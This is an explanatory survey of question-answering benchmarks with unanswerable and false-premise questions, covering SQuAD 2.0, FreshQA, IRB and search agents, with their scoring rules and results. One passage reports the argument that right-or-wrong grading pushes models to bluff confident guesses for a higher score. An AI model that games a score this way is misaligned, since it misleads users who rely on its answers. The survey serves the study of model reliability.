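# Benchmarks of unanswerable and false-premise questions for retrieval-augmented and search agents

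## What makes a question unanswerable for a system that searches

A question-answering benchmark is a fixed set of questions and a rule for grading the responses. Most benchmarks contain only questions that have an answer, and a system's grade is the share it gets right. Some also include unanswerable questions, which have no correct direct answer. SQuAD 2.0 (2018) is the best-known early example. A question may be unanswerable because the documents lack the fact, nobody knows it, the question assumes something untrue, or the question omits a detail needed to choose among several answers. On such questions the system should abstain, which means withholding a direct answer. It can say "I don't know", ask for clarification, or correct the mistaken assumption.

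Unanswerable questions are a particular problem for language models that search, because searching adds ways to go wrong. A closed-book model has no documents and can draw only on what it learned in training. When a model searches, the collection may not contain the fact, the search may miss it, or the model may disregard the results.

### Two ways of using a search tool

The older design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), named in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The paper's corpus, or document collection, was a copy of Wikipedia split into 21 million passages of 100 words each. The system stores a numerical vector for each passage in a searchable index. It converts the question into a vector too and retrieves the few passages whose vectors match best. A language model then reads the question and those passages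 and writes a response. The system retrieves only once, and the language model doesn't control the retrieval.

A search agent decides when to search and what to search for. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes how this works in a model trained to search. The model first writes out some reasoning. If it lacks a piece of information, it writes a search query between two special markers. The surrounding program detects the markers, runs the query and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The loop ends when the model writes a final answer or reaches a fixed limit on actions.

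A search agent can build its second query on what the first one found, which helps with questions that need several facts in sequence. It also has to decide when to stop, and it can usually do so once the answer appears in the results. If the question has no answer, there is no such stopping point, and the agent may keep searching long after further searches have stopped improving the result. This is known as over-searching.

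Neither design gives the model a clear signal that a search has failed. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) point out in *Search Engines Never Say No* that an ordinary search tool returns its top passages even when the index holds nothing that answers the query. The tool scores passages against the query and returns the best five, say, however low their scores. Engineers tune these scores to rank good passages above bad ones, not to detect when all of them are bad. A query about a fact missing from the index therefore returns five passages on related topics, in the same format as a successful search. The model has to work out from the text that the answer isn't there. Even if it does, it cannot tell from that one result whether it chose a poor query, the corpus has a gap, or nobody knows the fact.

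### Five cases

Suppose someone asks how many cubs a tiger gives birth to, and the system has only a paragraph about the tiger's stripes. The answer is *missing from the passage*, but it may well be in the next paragraph of the same article, where another search could find it. Test makers can produce this case at will. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that MuSiQue-Full, a set of questions that each require several facts, does so by removing the text that supports one of the steps and leaving the question unchanged.

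A question is also unanswerable when the answer is *missing from the corpus*. One of the questions Chandradevan and colleagues ask their agents is about the father of Laertes in *Hamlet*, who is Polonius. They block every passage of the Wikipedia articles that support the answer, along with any other passage that mentions it. The fact is still well known, but the system can no longer look it up. Such gaps also arise by accident. Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and found that 18 of the documents did not state the answer.

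*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of the other three. The answer to "Who won the 2030 World Cup in football?" is *unknown to anyone*, as are the answers to questions about unsolved scientific problems. "How many eggs do tigers lay?" has a *false premise*, since tigers bear live young. "What is the capital of Georgia?" is *underspecified* because it could refer to the country, whose capital is Tbilisi, or the American state, whose capital is Atlanta. Specifying which one is meant would make the question answerable.

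The first two cases depend on which documents the system can search, unlike the last three. The question about Laertes becomes answerable, with the same wording, if the deleted articles are restored. Chandradevan and colleagues base their whole test on this dependence, running each of 557 questions once with the supporting passages in the index and once without them. A question that assumes tigers lay eggs stays defective whatever documents are added, although a better corpus may help a system notice the false premise.

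The categories in this scheme can overlap, and a question's category can change over time. Whether a question is "unknown to anyone" depends on the date rather than the documents, so the World Cup question will have an ordinary answer once somebody wins the tournament. It could already count as a false-premise question, because its past tense assumes that the tournament has taken place. The Laertes question can also fit two categories. Homer has a Laertes too, the father of Odysseus, so unless the question names the play, it is underspecified as well as sometimes missing its evidence.

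In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a question is unanswerable. A benchmark usually records which documents support each answer, but labeling a question unanswerable whenever the system retrieves none of them can be wrong, because another document may also contain the answer. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (Kochergin and Konovalov, 2026) gives the example of a question about why glucose meters detect only glucose and not other sugars. The retriever missed the document that the benchmark credits but returned another explaining that the meter relies on an enzyme specific to D-glucose. Under this labeling rule, a system would be marked wrong for answering from that passage and right for abstaining.

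This happened often. Among retrieved sets that lacked every credited document, a judge model (a language model used for grading) found the answer in 28% when the retriever was the weakest of four and in 72% when it was the strongest. Stricter or more lenient judges gave different shares, but with all of them the label became less reliable as retrieval improved. Kochergin and Konovalov also cite an analysis by Asai and Choi (2021) of TyDi QA, a multilingual question set, in which 50–74% of the questions that annotators had marked unanswerable were marked that way because retrieval had missed the answer.

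### How a run can end

A run on any of these questions can end in a correct answer, a wrong answer, an abstention, a correction of the premise, or an exhausted search budget. Benchmarks define these categories differently.

When the corpus lacks the evidence, a model can still answer correctly because it may remember the fact from training. In the original RAG experiments, Lewis and colleagues' system correctly answered 11.8% of the questions from Natural Questions, a standard factual set, for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy text from a passage. Do Rosario and colleagues, who work for a company that sells a RAG product, count it as a violation, and their scoring treats a correct answer to one of the 18 uncovered questions exactly like a wrong one. Both positions are defensible. Someone who wants to know a fact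 about *Hamlet* loses nothing if the model supplies it from memory. A firm that deploys an assistant over its own contracts has good reason to object, because a model that answers from memory when its memory is reliable will probably also do so when it isn't.

A system asked how many eggs a tiger lays can reply that tigers don't lay eggs. Correcting the premise is a form of abstention in the broad sense, because the response doesn't give a number. It is more useful than "I don't know", which leaves the person believing that tigers lay eggs. A test that accepts any abstention gives both responses the same credit. HopRefusalBench, a test of multi-step searches, gives full credit only if the response identifies the defect in the question.

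Only agents can exhaust a search budget, and how often they do so depends partly on the test's rules. Chandradevan and colleagues allow eight searches, as does HopRefusalBench. After the eighth, Chandradevan and colleagues prompt the agent for a final answer, so a run that was making no progress usually ends in a right answer, a wrong answer or an abstention. HopRefusalBench doesn't prompt the agent again and records the exhausted budget as a separate outcome. The same agent would therefore look more prone to wrong answers in the first study and more prone to endless searching in the second.

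### When it pays to answer

Each outcome needs a score, and the score determines which behaviour comes out ahead. Let a correct answer earn 1 point, let a wrong answer cost *k* points, and let abstention earn 0. If a system has probability *p* of being right, the expected value of answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*k*) = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

Answering is at least as good as abstaining when this is zero or more. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *k*) ≥ *k*, so the system should answer only when *p* is at least *k*/(*k* + 1).

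| Cost of a wrong answer | Answer only if *p* is at least | Value of answering at *p* = 0.3 | at *p* = 0.6 | at *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| *k* = 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| *k* = 4 | 0.8 | −2.5 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

A system that is 60% sure should answer under the first two rules and abstain under the third. With *k* = 0, which is plain accuracy, it should answer however unsure it is, because a wrong guess loses no points. The middle row deducts as much for an error as it awards for a correct answer. Do Rosario and colleagues chose *k* = 4 because they thought an assistant working from a company's documents should answer only when it is at least 80% confident.

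Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) address the top row in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They prove that under right-or-wrong grading, with no credit for abstaining, abstention is never the best response, whatever the system's beliefs about the correct answer. The proof is trivial, as they acknowledge, and the argument depends on how common such grading is. Of ten widely used benchmarks that they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. A model that always guesses will therefore rank higher on nearly all of these tests than one with the same knowledge that admits when it is unsure. Kalai and colleagues conclude that developers who optimise for such rankings end up with models that bluff, much like students facing an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. The incentive follows from the scoring rule, but they argue only by analogy that it explains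 bluffing in actual models, and they do not measure how much of it.

Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess. A good search raises *p*, the probability of a correct answer, on questions that the corpus can answer. But when the search returns nothing useful, *p* falls to the model's chance of answering correctly from memory, and under right-or-wrong grading even a small *p* justifies a guess.

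Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question's instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. This reverses the rule above, since a threshold of *k*/(*k* + 1) gives a penalty of *k*. (For *t* = 0.75 their paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.) They want the threshold stated because the best behaviour depends on it. If a test doesn't disclose its penalty, cautious and bold answering amount to different guesses at *k*.

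The scoring so far gives no credit for abstaining. On unanswerable questions, *p* is zero by definition, so with *k* = 0 a fabricated answer and an honest refusal both score zero, and accuracy does not distinguish them. A benchmark can address this by penalizing wrong answers, as the RAG benchmark CRAG does, or by giving credit for abstaining on questions marked unanswerable. The second approach usually involves reporting two figures: answer accuracy, the share of answerable questions that a system answers correctly, and abstention accuracy, the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains.

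Giving credit for correct abstentions changes the threshold for answering. If a correct abstention earns 1 point and the system estimates a probability *u* that a question is unanswerable, the expected score for abstaining is *u*. The system should answer only if the expected score for answering, *p* − *k*(1 − *p*), is at least *u*. On a test where half the questions are unanswerable, a system that cannot tell which ones they are should set *u* at 0.5 and answer only when *p* is at least 0.5, even if wrong answers carry no penalty. The scheme also depends on accurate labels. If the benchmark marks the glucose-meter question unanswerable, a system that has found the explanation earns the point by abstaining.

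## SQuAD 2.0: questions whose answer is missing from a paragraph

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) tests reading rather than searching. A system receives a question and one paragraph from a Wikipedia article, and it answers by copying a run of words from the paragraph. In the original version, released in 2016, every paragraph contained the answer to its question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) argued that systems could therefore pick whichever phrase looked most related to the question without checking that the paragraph supported it. SQuAD 2.0 adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to about 97,000 of the old ones. A question counts as unanswerable if the answer is missing from its paragraph, even if another document contains it.

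### Writing questions that look answerable

Rajpurkar and colleagues hired online crowdworkers and gave each a whole article. For every paragraph, the workers wrote up to five questions that nobody could answer from that paragraph alone. Each question had to mention people, places or things in the paragraph, and the worker had to highlight a plausible wrong answer of the kind the question asked for. The instructions suggested altering an existing question. In their example, "What is decentralization according to the United Nations Development Programme?" becomes unanswerable when "the local government" replaces the UN agency, because the paragraph mentions local government but doesn't give the local government's definition of decentralization.

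Both requirements prevent systems from using shortcuts to detect unanswerable questions. If these questions shared few words with their paragraphs, a system could detect them by counting the overlap. If a question asked which company was founded in 1992 and the paragraph mentioned no company, a system could abstain without understanding the question or the paragraph. Earlier test sets had this weakness. In *Zero-Shot Relation Extraction via Reading Comprehension* (2017), 65% of the automatically generated unanswerable examples had no plausible answer in the text.

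One published example uses a paragraph about American conservation law that lists a bird conservation act of 1929, a 1937 treaty against hunting right and gray whales, and the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question is "What was the name of the 1937 treaty?" The treaty has a name, but the paragraph omits it. The worker's plausible answer is "Bald Eagle Protection Act", which a system could easily return if it looks for the name of a law near the date 1937. To abstain, the system has to recognise that this name belongs to a law passed three years later.

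Rajpurkar and colleagues read 100 of the unanswerable questions in the development set, the portion that researchers use to tune a system before its final test. They sorted the questions by what made them unanswerable:

| Category | Share | What the paragraph contains | What the question asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 9% | Hospital pharmacies have begun to outsource risky preparations | Which functions pharmacies have never outsourced |
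| Antonym | 20% | The extinction of the dinosaurs let rainforest spread | Whose extinction made rainforests decline |
| Swapped name, number or date | 21% | A sea-level projection from a third assessment report | The projection in the fourth report |
| Mutual exclusion | 15% | BSkyB waived a charge for customers with two or more premium channels | What BSkyB gave away unconditionally |
| Impossible condition | 4% | Union forces left Jacksonville, fought at Olustee, then returned and stayed | The battle after which they left for good |
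| Other cases with no answer | 24% | A 2011 study linked the Black Death to the bacterium *Y. pestis* | Who discovered *Y. pestis* |
| Answerable after all | 7% | | |

*Unanswerable Questions about Images and Texts* (Davis, 2021) classifies every category except the last as a form of invalid premise. That fits the rainforest question, which assumes that some extinction made rainforests decline, but not the question about *Y. pestis*, since somebody did discover the bacterium. SQuAD 2.0 gives both questions the same label, although a system with a search tool could answer the *Y. pestis* question from another document and might have to correct the premise of the rainforest question.

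The 7% in the last row are labeling errors. If that rate holds across the development set, a perfect reader would answer about 400 questions that the benchmark marks unanswerable and so lose about 3.5 points. The rate is only a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of 100.

### Scoring and the no-answer threshold

SQuAD reports two scores. Exact match is 1 if the response matches a reference answer and 0 otherwise. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of the fraction of the response's words that appear in the reference answer and the fraction of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. If the reference is "Bald Eagle Protection Act" and the system returns "Eagle Protection Act", the fractions are 3/3 and 3/4, so F1 is 2 × 1 × 0.75 / 1.75, or about 0.86.

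On an unanswerable question, an empty answer earns 1 on both measures and any other response earns 0. A wrong answer carries no extra penalty. The benchmark's overall score is the average across all questions, written as a percentage.

A system that always abstains scores 50.07% on the development set, where 5,945 of 11,873 questions are unanswerable, and 48.9% on the test set, where 4,332 of 8,862 are. A system that always answers would score only 49.9% on the development set even if it got every answerable question right. A score well above 50% therefore requires some ability to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

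*BERT* (2018), which introduced a language model that many later SQuAD entries used, describes a simple way of making this decision. The model gives every word in the paragraph one score as the possible start of the answer and another as its possible end. Adding the start score of the first word to the end score of the last gives the score for a phrase. The model also calculates a score for "no answer" in the same way, using a special marker placed before the question. The system answers only if

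best phrase score > no-answer score + τ,

where τ is a fixed threshold. If the best phrase scores 6 and "no answer" scores 5, the system answers when τ is 0 and abstains when τ is 2. The researchers choose the value of τ that gives the highest F1 on the development set.

Tuning the threshold helps partly because about a third of the training questions are unanswerable, compared with half of the development questions. Suppose a model has learned the training proportions and gives a question a one-in-three chance of being unanswerable. If the questions are otherwise alike, the true chance on the development set is about one in two, because the ratio of unanswerable to answerable questions has doubled. The system in *U-Net* (2018) uses a threshold of 0.7 instead of the default 0.5 for this reason, which makes it abstain more often. The change lowered its score on answerable questions and raised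 it on unanswerable ones.

Tuning can also make a failed system's score look respectable. In *Exploring Neural Net Augmentation to BERT for Question Answering on SQUAD 2.0* (2019), one network scored 7.51 F1 on the development set before threshold tuning and 50.07 afterwards. Its exact-match score was also 50.07, the same score a system would get by abstaining on every question, so the tuning had almost certainly stopped the network from answering at all. Reporting answer accuracy and abstention accuracy separately would have made this obvious.

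### From 66% to above the human score

The best of the three models that Rajpurkar and colleagues tested scored 85.8 F1 on SQuAD 1.1, the previous version, and 66.3 on SQuAD 2.0. The human score on SQuAD 2.0 was 89.5, based on a majority vote among crowdworkers who gave an average of 4.8 answers per question. A system that always abstains would score 48.9, so the model was closer to that baseline than to human performance.

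The plausible wrong answers misled the models. When a model answered an unanswerable question, it returned the worker's highlighted phrase word for word about half the time. People gave that phrase in 46% of their wrong answers to such questions. Automatically generated unanswerable questions were much easier. The best model reached 67.6 F1 on the development set with the handwritten questions, compared with 83.0 when the unanswerable questions came from pairing existing questions with other paragraphs of the same article, and 89.6 when a program swapped names, numbers or antonyms.

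Systems soon caught up with humans on SQuAD 2.0. BERT scored 83.1 F1 on the test set later in 2018. On Stanford's public leaderboard, a system from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the company iFLYTEK passed the human score on 20 March 2019, with 89.474 F1 against 89.452. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) gives the time from the first results to this point as 10 months, compared with 25 months for SQuAD 1.1. The lead of 0.02 points means little, but the best entry had reached 93.2 by June 2021.

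In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) argue that such comparisons are unfair to people. The crowdworkers had about a minute per question and earned $10.50 an hour, which may not have encouraged their best work. Models also have an advantage over people answering from the paragraph, because they can learn accidental patterns in the training data that help them match the reference answers. These are good reasons to doubt that the systems read better than a careful person, though the paper doesn't estimate how much higher the human score should be.

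Sulem, Hay and Roth (2021), in *Do We Know What We Don't Know?*, tested more directly whether the skill transfers to other questions. They trained a BERT model on SQuAD 2.0 and asked it very simple questions about single sentences. For example, they asked "When was the arrest?" about the sentence "He was arrested for his crimes", which contains no date or time. The model abstained on only 28% of such questions, compared with 78% of the unanswerable questions in SQuAD's development set. When the sentence contained a misleading phrase of the right type, it abstained on 21%.

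The design of SQuAD 2.0 may have contributed to this failure, because its unanswerable questions are supposed to come with a plausible answer, so a model trained on them sees few easier cases. That doesn't explain why the model did even worse when a plausible answer was present. Training it first on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other, raised the two figures to 76% and 46%. The model scored 81 F1 on SQuAD 2.0, well below the leading systems, which might not have failed as badly. Still, the results show that a model can do well on SQuAD's unanswerable questions and fail on questions that most people would find trivial.

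### Written questions and natural ones

SQuAD 2.0's crowdworkers knew the paragraph and deliberately wrote questions it couldn't answer. People normally ask questions because they don't know the answer, often before they have seen any document. In *A Qualitative Comparison of CoQA, SQuAD 2.0 and QuAC*, Yatskar (2018) examined how much this difference matters by categorizing the unanswerable questions from 50 passages in each dataset. QuAC and CoQA consist of conversations about a text, and in QuAC the person asking can't see the text.

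In QuAC, 71% of the unanswerable questions asked for information that the passage could reasonably have contained but didn't, compared with 16% in SQuAD 2.0. Another 21% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions had a false premise, and 21% were what Yatskar calls "entity salad", nonsensical combinations of real or invented names. In QuAC, 5.5% were entity salad and none had a false premise. The CoQA sample had only five unanswerable questions, two of them mislabeled. Yatskar also judged 11% of SQuAD's unanswerable questions to be answerable, compared with 7% in the original analysis.

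Models trained on either SQuAD 2.0 or QuAC did badly on the other. A model trained on QuAC scored 25.4 F1 on SQuAD 2.0's development set, about half the score for always abstaining. The same model design scored 70.5 when trained on SQuAD 2.0. Training on SQuAD 2.0 gave 34.3 on QuAC, compared with 60.6 for training on QuAC. QuAC's conversational format accounts for some of the drop, so these figures don't isolate the ability to recognise unanswerable questions.

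Asai and Choi (2020), in *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA*, studied two datasets of questions from people who wanted to know the answer. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and TyDi QA consists of questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote without knowing the answer. In both datasets, annotators looked for an answer to each question on a Wikipedia page they were given. Asai and Choi, with help from native speakers, investigated 800 questions for which the annotators had found no answer.

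| Why the question had no answer | Natural Questions (450 questions) | TyDi QA (350 questions, range across five languages) |
|---|---|---|
| A factual answer that the page did not contain | 25% | 50–74% |
| Needs a long explanation that no single paragraph gives | 20% | 0–11% |
| Needs facts from several paragraphs or pages | 6% | 0–32% |
| Vague, subjective or badly formed question | 38% | 2–14% |
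| False premise | 3% | 0–6% |
| Annotator missed an answer on the page | 8% | 1–18% |

Few questions had false premises. One that did asks which Harry Potter film came out in 2008, but none did because the studio had postponed the sixth film to 2009. Far more often, the dataset had supplied the wrong page. Asai and Choi found answers elsewhere for some of the factual questions in Natural Questions. About three-quarters of these answers were outside Wikipedia, and 22% were on another Wikipedia page.

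Asai and Choi also measured how far a model could get without reading anything. They trained a classifier to predict from the question alone whether it was answerable, then compared it with systems that also saw the text:

| | SQuAD 2.0 | Natural Questions | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choosing the more common label | 50.0% | 58.9% | 58.2% |
| Question only | 63.0% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Question and text | 94.1% | 82.5% | 79.4% |

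The classifier's 63% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 from the questions alone shows that the crowdworkers' wording gave some clues. Asai and Choi found the figure surprisingly low and suggest that the workers succeeded in imitating answerable questions. But on all three datasets the classifier does 12 to 14 points better than always guessing the more common label, so much of the gap between datasets in question-only accuracy comes from their mix of labels. The datasets differ more in how much a system gains from reading the text, which is 31 points on SQuAD 2.0 and about 10 on each of the others.

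The comparison in the last row isn't exact, because the systems differ and the one for TyDi QA was only a baseline. Part of the difficulty also comes from disagreement over the labels. In Natural Questions, pairs of annotators agreed only 79% of the time on whether a question was answerable, which is less often than the model matched the label. SQuAD's unanswerable questions are more clear-cut because their writers intended them to be unanswerable.

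### From one paragraph to a corpus

A search system has to choose what to read before it can decide whether the text contains an answer. SQuAD 2.0 gives the system the right paragraph, while Natural Questions gives it a page with 131 paragraphs on average. Asai and Choi measured the effect by giving a system, ETC, information it would normally have to work out. Its F1 on short answers was 57.4. Giving it the correct paragraph raised this to 62.4, and telling it what type of answer the page contained, if any, raised it to 62.5. With both, it reached 68.3, well above the 57.5 of a single human annotator. Even when the system already had the page, choosing the paragraph and deciding whether to answer were separate problems of about equal size.

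Searching a corpus also creates more opportunities for a false answer. If a system wrongly finds an answer in 5% of passages that don't contain one, and its errors are independent, it will give at least one false answer in ten such passages about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Real errors won't be independent, and many passages will be easier to reject than SQuAD's deliberately misleading ones. But search engines favour passages that resemble the question, which can mislead a model in much the same way. The model that Asai and Choi tested confidently answered "Billy Joel" when given the question "who sang the song angel of my life" and a page about Billy Joel's "My Life".

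The no-answer threshold doesn't transfer easily either. Developers working on SQuAD 2.0 could tune it on a development set in which half the questions were unanswerable, knowing that the test set had nearly the same mix. The operator of a search system usually doesn't know what proportion of future questions will have no answer in the corpus, and that proportion can change when someone adds or removes documents.

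SQuAD 2.0 didn't need a rule for correct answers from memory, because the systems of 2018 could only copy phrases from the paragraph. Davis points out that datasets of this kind rarely include questions that a reader could answer by combining the text with general knowledge. His example is a question about which war the Battle of Olustee was part of. The text mentions Union and Confederate forces without naming the war, but many American readers would know it was the Civil War. A current language model would probably know too, and if SQuAD 2.0 marked the question unanswerable, the model would score zero for the correct answer.

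## FreshQA: false premises put to models with web search

Vu, Iyyer and colleagues (2023) introduced FreshQA in *FreshLLMs*. Unlike SQuAD 2.0, it supplies no documents and compares responses with the current state of the world. A quarter of its questions have a false premise, such as "In which round did Novak Djokovic lose at the 2022 Australian Open?" Djokovic didn't play in the tournament because of his vaccination status.

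### Questions whose answers change

The 600 questions come from researchers and paid freelancers, who tried to write questions that a person might type into a search engine. Vu and colleagues sorted the questions with valid premises into three types, according to whether the answer never changes (which breed of dog Elizabeth II was famous for keeping), changes over several years (how many vehicle models Tesla offers) or changes within a year (which game last won the Spiel des Jahres, a board-game prize). False-premise questions are the fourth type. Each type has 125 questions in the test set and 25 in the development set.

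To keep the answers current, Vu and colleagues left out questions whose answers change more than once a week and gave each remaining question a date for its next review. In October 2024 the FreshLLMs code repository still included a promise of updates weekly or on request. An update can change a question's type. "How long has Elon Musk been married to his current spouse?" had a false premise in 2023 but would have an ordinary answer if he remarried. Scores from different dates therefore come from slightly different tests. The published percentages from the main evaluation on 26 April 2023 fit 124 false-premise questions rather than 125, so one question had probably changed type by then.

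### Correcting a premise and abstaining

On a false-premise question, FreshQA gives credit only if the response points out that the premise is false. In one published grading example, the question is how much longer the basketball player Brittney Griner will spend in a Russian prison, although Russia had released her in 2022. The model replied that it had no information to suggest she was in one, and got no credit because the rules require a confident and definite answer. "Zero" also failed as a response to "How many times has Jeremy Corbyn served as Prime Minister of the UK?", because it doesn't explicitly reject the premise. This is harsh, since "zero" implies that he never held the office. The correction also has to be accurate. A response about Lionel Messi's second World Cup failed because it said he had never won a World Cup, when he had won his first in 2022.

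Correcting a false premise takes more information than abstaining. A model can answer "I don't know" whenever it lacks support for an answer, but to correct the question about Griner it needs the information that she is free. A model whose training data ends in 2021 can't get that information without searching, so "I don't know" would be its honest response. FreshQA scores that response zero, the same score it gives an answer with an invented release date.

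FreshQA also gives no credit for abstaining on questions with valid premises. A system that always abstains scores 0%, compared with about 50% on SQuAD 2.0, and a wrong guess scores no worse than abstaining. This makes FreshQA a poor test of whether a model recognises the limits of its knowledge. CRAG, a RAG benchmark from 2024, has a lower standard for correcting false premises, since it accepts the fixed response "invalid question".

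Vu and colleagues graded every response in two ways. Under *Relaxed* grading, the main answer must be right, but the response may contain outdated or invented details that don't significantly affect it. Under *Strict* grading, a response with any false or outdated statement gets no credit. A response that warns about the model's training cutoff passes only if the fact has clearly not changed since. For example, one response said that Musk had not bought the games company Activision Blizzard as of September 2021. This corrects the question's premise, but it fails under Strict because he could have bought the company later.

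Such warnings were common in 2023. GPT-4 without search corrected 66.9% of false premises under Relaxed grading but only 33.9% under Strict. Disagreement between graders explains little of this gap, since two graders working independently on 100 responses agreed on 99% under Relaxed and 96% under Strict.

### Adding search results to the prompt

FreshPrompt, the search method Vu and colleagues built for these questions, sends each question to Google word for word and collects the ordinary results, the answer box and the related questions. It turns each result into a short entry with the source, date, title and a snippet, then sorts the entries so that the newest come last, closest to the question. GPT-4 received 10 entries per question and GPT-3.5 received five. The prompt also contained five worked examples, a few of them with false premises. Because FreshPrompt searches only once, it is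 a form of RAG rather than a search agent.

The table gives the percentage of questions each system answered correctly. In the rows marked "premise check", the prompt also included the instruction "Please check if the question contains a valid premise before answering".

| System, April 2023 | Valid premises, Strict | Valid premises, Relaxed | False premises, Strict | False premises, Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
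| GPT-3.5 alone | 26.1 | 32.4 | 25.8 | 32.3 |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt | 62.5 | 68.9 | 36.3 | 41.1 |
| GPT-3.5 with FreshPrompt and premise check | 27.1 | 33.5 | 59.7 | 63.7 |
| GPT-4 alone | 26.9 | 39.6 | 33.9 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt | 77.1 | 78.7 | 71.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-4 with FreshPrompt and premise check | 74.2 | 76.3 | 77.4 | 86.3 |

OpenAI has long since replaced both models, but the differences between the columns are still informative. Under Relaxed grading, search results raised GPT-4's score by 39 points on questions with valid premises but only 8 points on those with false premises. Under Strict grading, the gain on false premises was 37 points, but much of that probably comes from GPT-4 no longer warning that its knowledge might be out of date.

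The 8-point gain came entirely from questions about recent events. Of the 93 false-premise questions about earlier years, GPT-4 corrected 78 without search and 75 with it. Of the 31 about 2022 or later, it corrected 5 without search and 18 with it. Search supplied facts that were missing from the model's training, but it didn't help the model challenge premises it already had the knowledge to reject.

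Search could also lower accuracy on false premises. Vu and colleagues tested another method, Self-Ask, in which the model breaks a question into simpler ones and answers them through Google. This nearly doubled GPT-3.5's Strict accuracy on valid premises, from 26.1% to 51.1%, but halved it on false premises, from 25.8% to 12.9%. Breaking a question into parts may lead a model to accept the premise without checking it, although the two methods also used different worked examples.

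### The cost of checking every premise

The premise check made both models better at correcting false premises but worse at answering questions with valid ones. GPT-3.5's Strict accuracy on valid premises fell by 35 points, which erased almost all the benefit of search, while GPT-4's fell by only about 3 points. GPT-3.5 had probably started to reject true premises, though Vu and colleagues don't break down the errors.

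Whether the instruction is worth including depends on how common false premises are. If it adds *g* points on false premises and costs *c* points on valid ones, it raises overall accuracy only when the share of false-premise questions is above

*c* / (*c* + *g*).

For GPT-4, this comes to 2.9/(2.9 + 6.4), or 31%, under Strict grading and 18% under Relaxed. For GPT-3.5, it is 60% under Strict. False-premise questions make up about 25% of FreshQA, so GPT-4's overall score fell slightly under Strict and rose slightly under Relaxed.

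The share of real questions with false premises varies a lot. Vu and colleagues cite CREPE, a set of 8,400 questions from Reddit, where annotators found false premises in 25%. In the Google searches that Asai and Choi examined, only 3% of the questions without an answer had a false premise. An assistant that receives mostly ordinary search queries would therefore have been less accurate with the instruction, even using GPT-4. This calculation counts both kinds of error equally, and a developer who cares more about avoiding the confirmation of false beliefs could reasonably accept the loss.

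### IRB: false premises made by altering facts

Writing and updating questions by hand takes a lot of work. *IRB* (Do, Taleka and colleagues, February 2026) describes a program that generates them from Wikipedia. The program takes a sentence that cites a source, checks that the source supports it, and has a language model break the sentence into simple relations, such as "David Heyman – founder of – Heyday Films". It then hides one item, which becomes the answer, and a language model writes a question from the rest.

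To make a false-premise question, the program also alters one of the remaining details. It can give a person a random surname, move a date, swap a country or change a quantity. One example is "What geological formation located in Peru contains fossils of Sinoeocrinus lui?", where Peru has presumably replaced the real country. Generating 1,838 questions cost about $18 and took 16 hours. Do and colleagues used 1,000 of these questions, 200 of which have false premises.

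Random changes don't guarantee a false premise, since a new surname might belong to a real person who fits the description. Human reviewers approved 189 of 200 sampled questions, but Do and colleagues don't give a separate figure for the false-premise ones.

In IRB, models receive five documents from a fixed collection of the web pages that Wikipedia cites. Their instructions are to respond "False premise question" if the question contains a false assumption and "I don't know" if they are uncertain. On a false-premise question, only the first response earns credit. FreshQA also gives no credit for ordinary abstention, but IRB accepts a label that doesn't identify which detail is wrong. This rewards models that overuse the label. Without documents, DeepSeek-R1 had the highest score on false premises, 39.5%, which Do and colleagues attribute to a tendency to apply the label to any question.

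Retrieval raised accuracy on questions with valid premises for all eight models. On questions with false premises, it raised accuracy for four models and lowered it for the other four. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort improved from 24% to 50.5%, while GPT-4.1 mini fell from 10% to 1.5%.

To separate what a model knows from what it retrieves, Do and colleagues divide the questions into four conditions, based on whether the model answers correctly without documents and whether the search returns all the source documents. For a false-premise question, the source documents are those that support the original, unaltered fact. The table shows accuracy in percent.

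| Condition | Right without documents | Source documents retrieved | GPT-5, valid | GPT-5, false | GPT-4.1, valid | GPT-4.1, false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | Yes | Yes | 96.9 | 85.2 (27) | 97.4 | 0 (1) |
| Resilience | Yes | No | 87.9 | 69.2 (13) | 68.9 | 100 (1) |
| Augmentation | No | Yes | 84.4 | 46.3 (108) | 87.7 | 3.4 (134) |
| Hopeless | No | No | 53.7 | 36.5 (52) | 52.7 | 0 (64) |

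The numbers in brackets are estimates of how many false-premise questions each figure is based on. Do and colleagues don't publish these counts, but the percentages for several models fit a split of 135 questions with the source documents retrieved and 65 without. The fit isn't perfect. It implies that GPT-5 got 20% of these questions right without documents, but the reported figure is 24%.

GPT-4.1's 100% score appears to rest on a single question. Do and colleagues conclude from the Resilience condition that a failed search can help, because models discard obviously irrelevant documents and rely on what they know. The evidence for this is weak. GPT-5 did worse in that condition than when retrieval succeeded. The clearest support comes from Llama-4-Scout, which seems to have answered 10 of 19 questions correctly after failed searches and 8 of 43 after successful ones. But they describe this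 model, too, as overusing the false-premise label.

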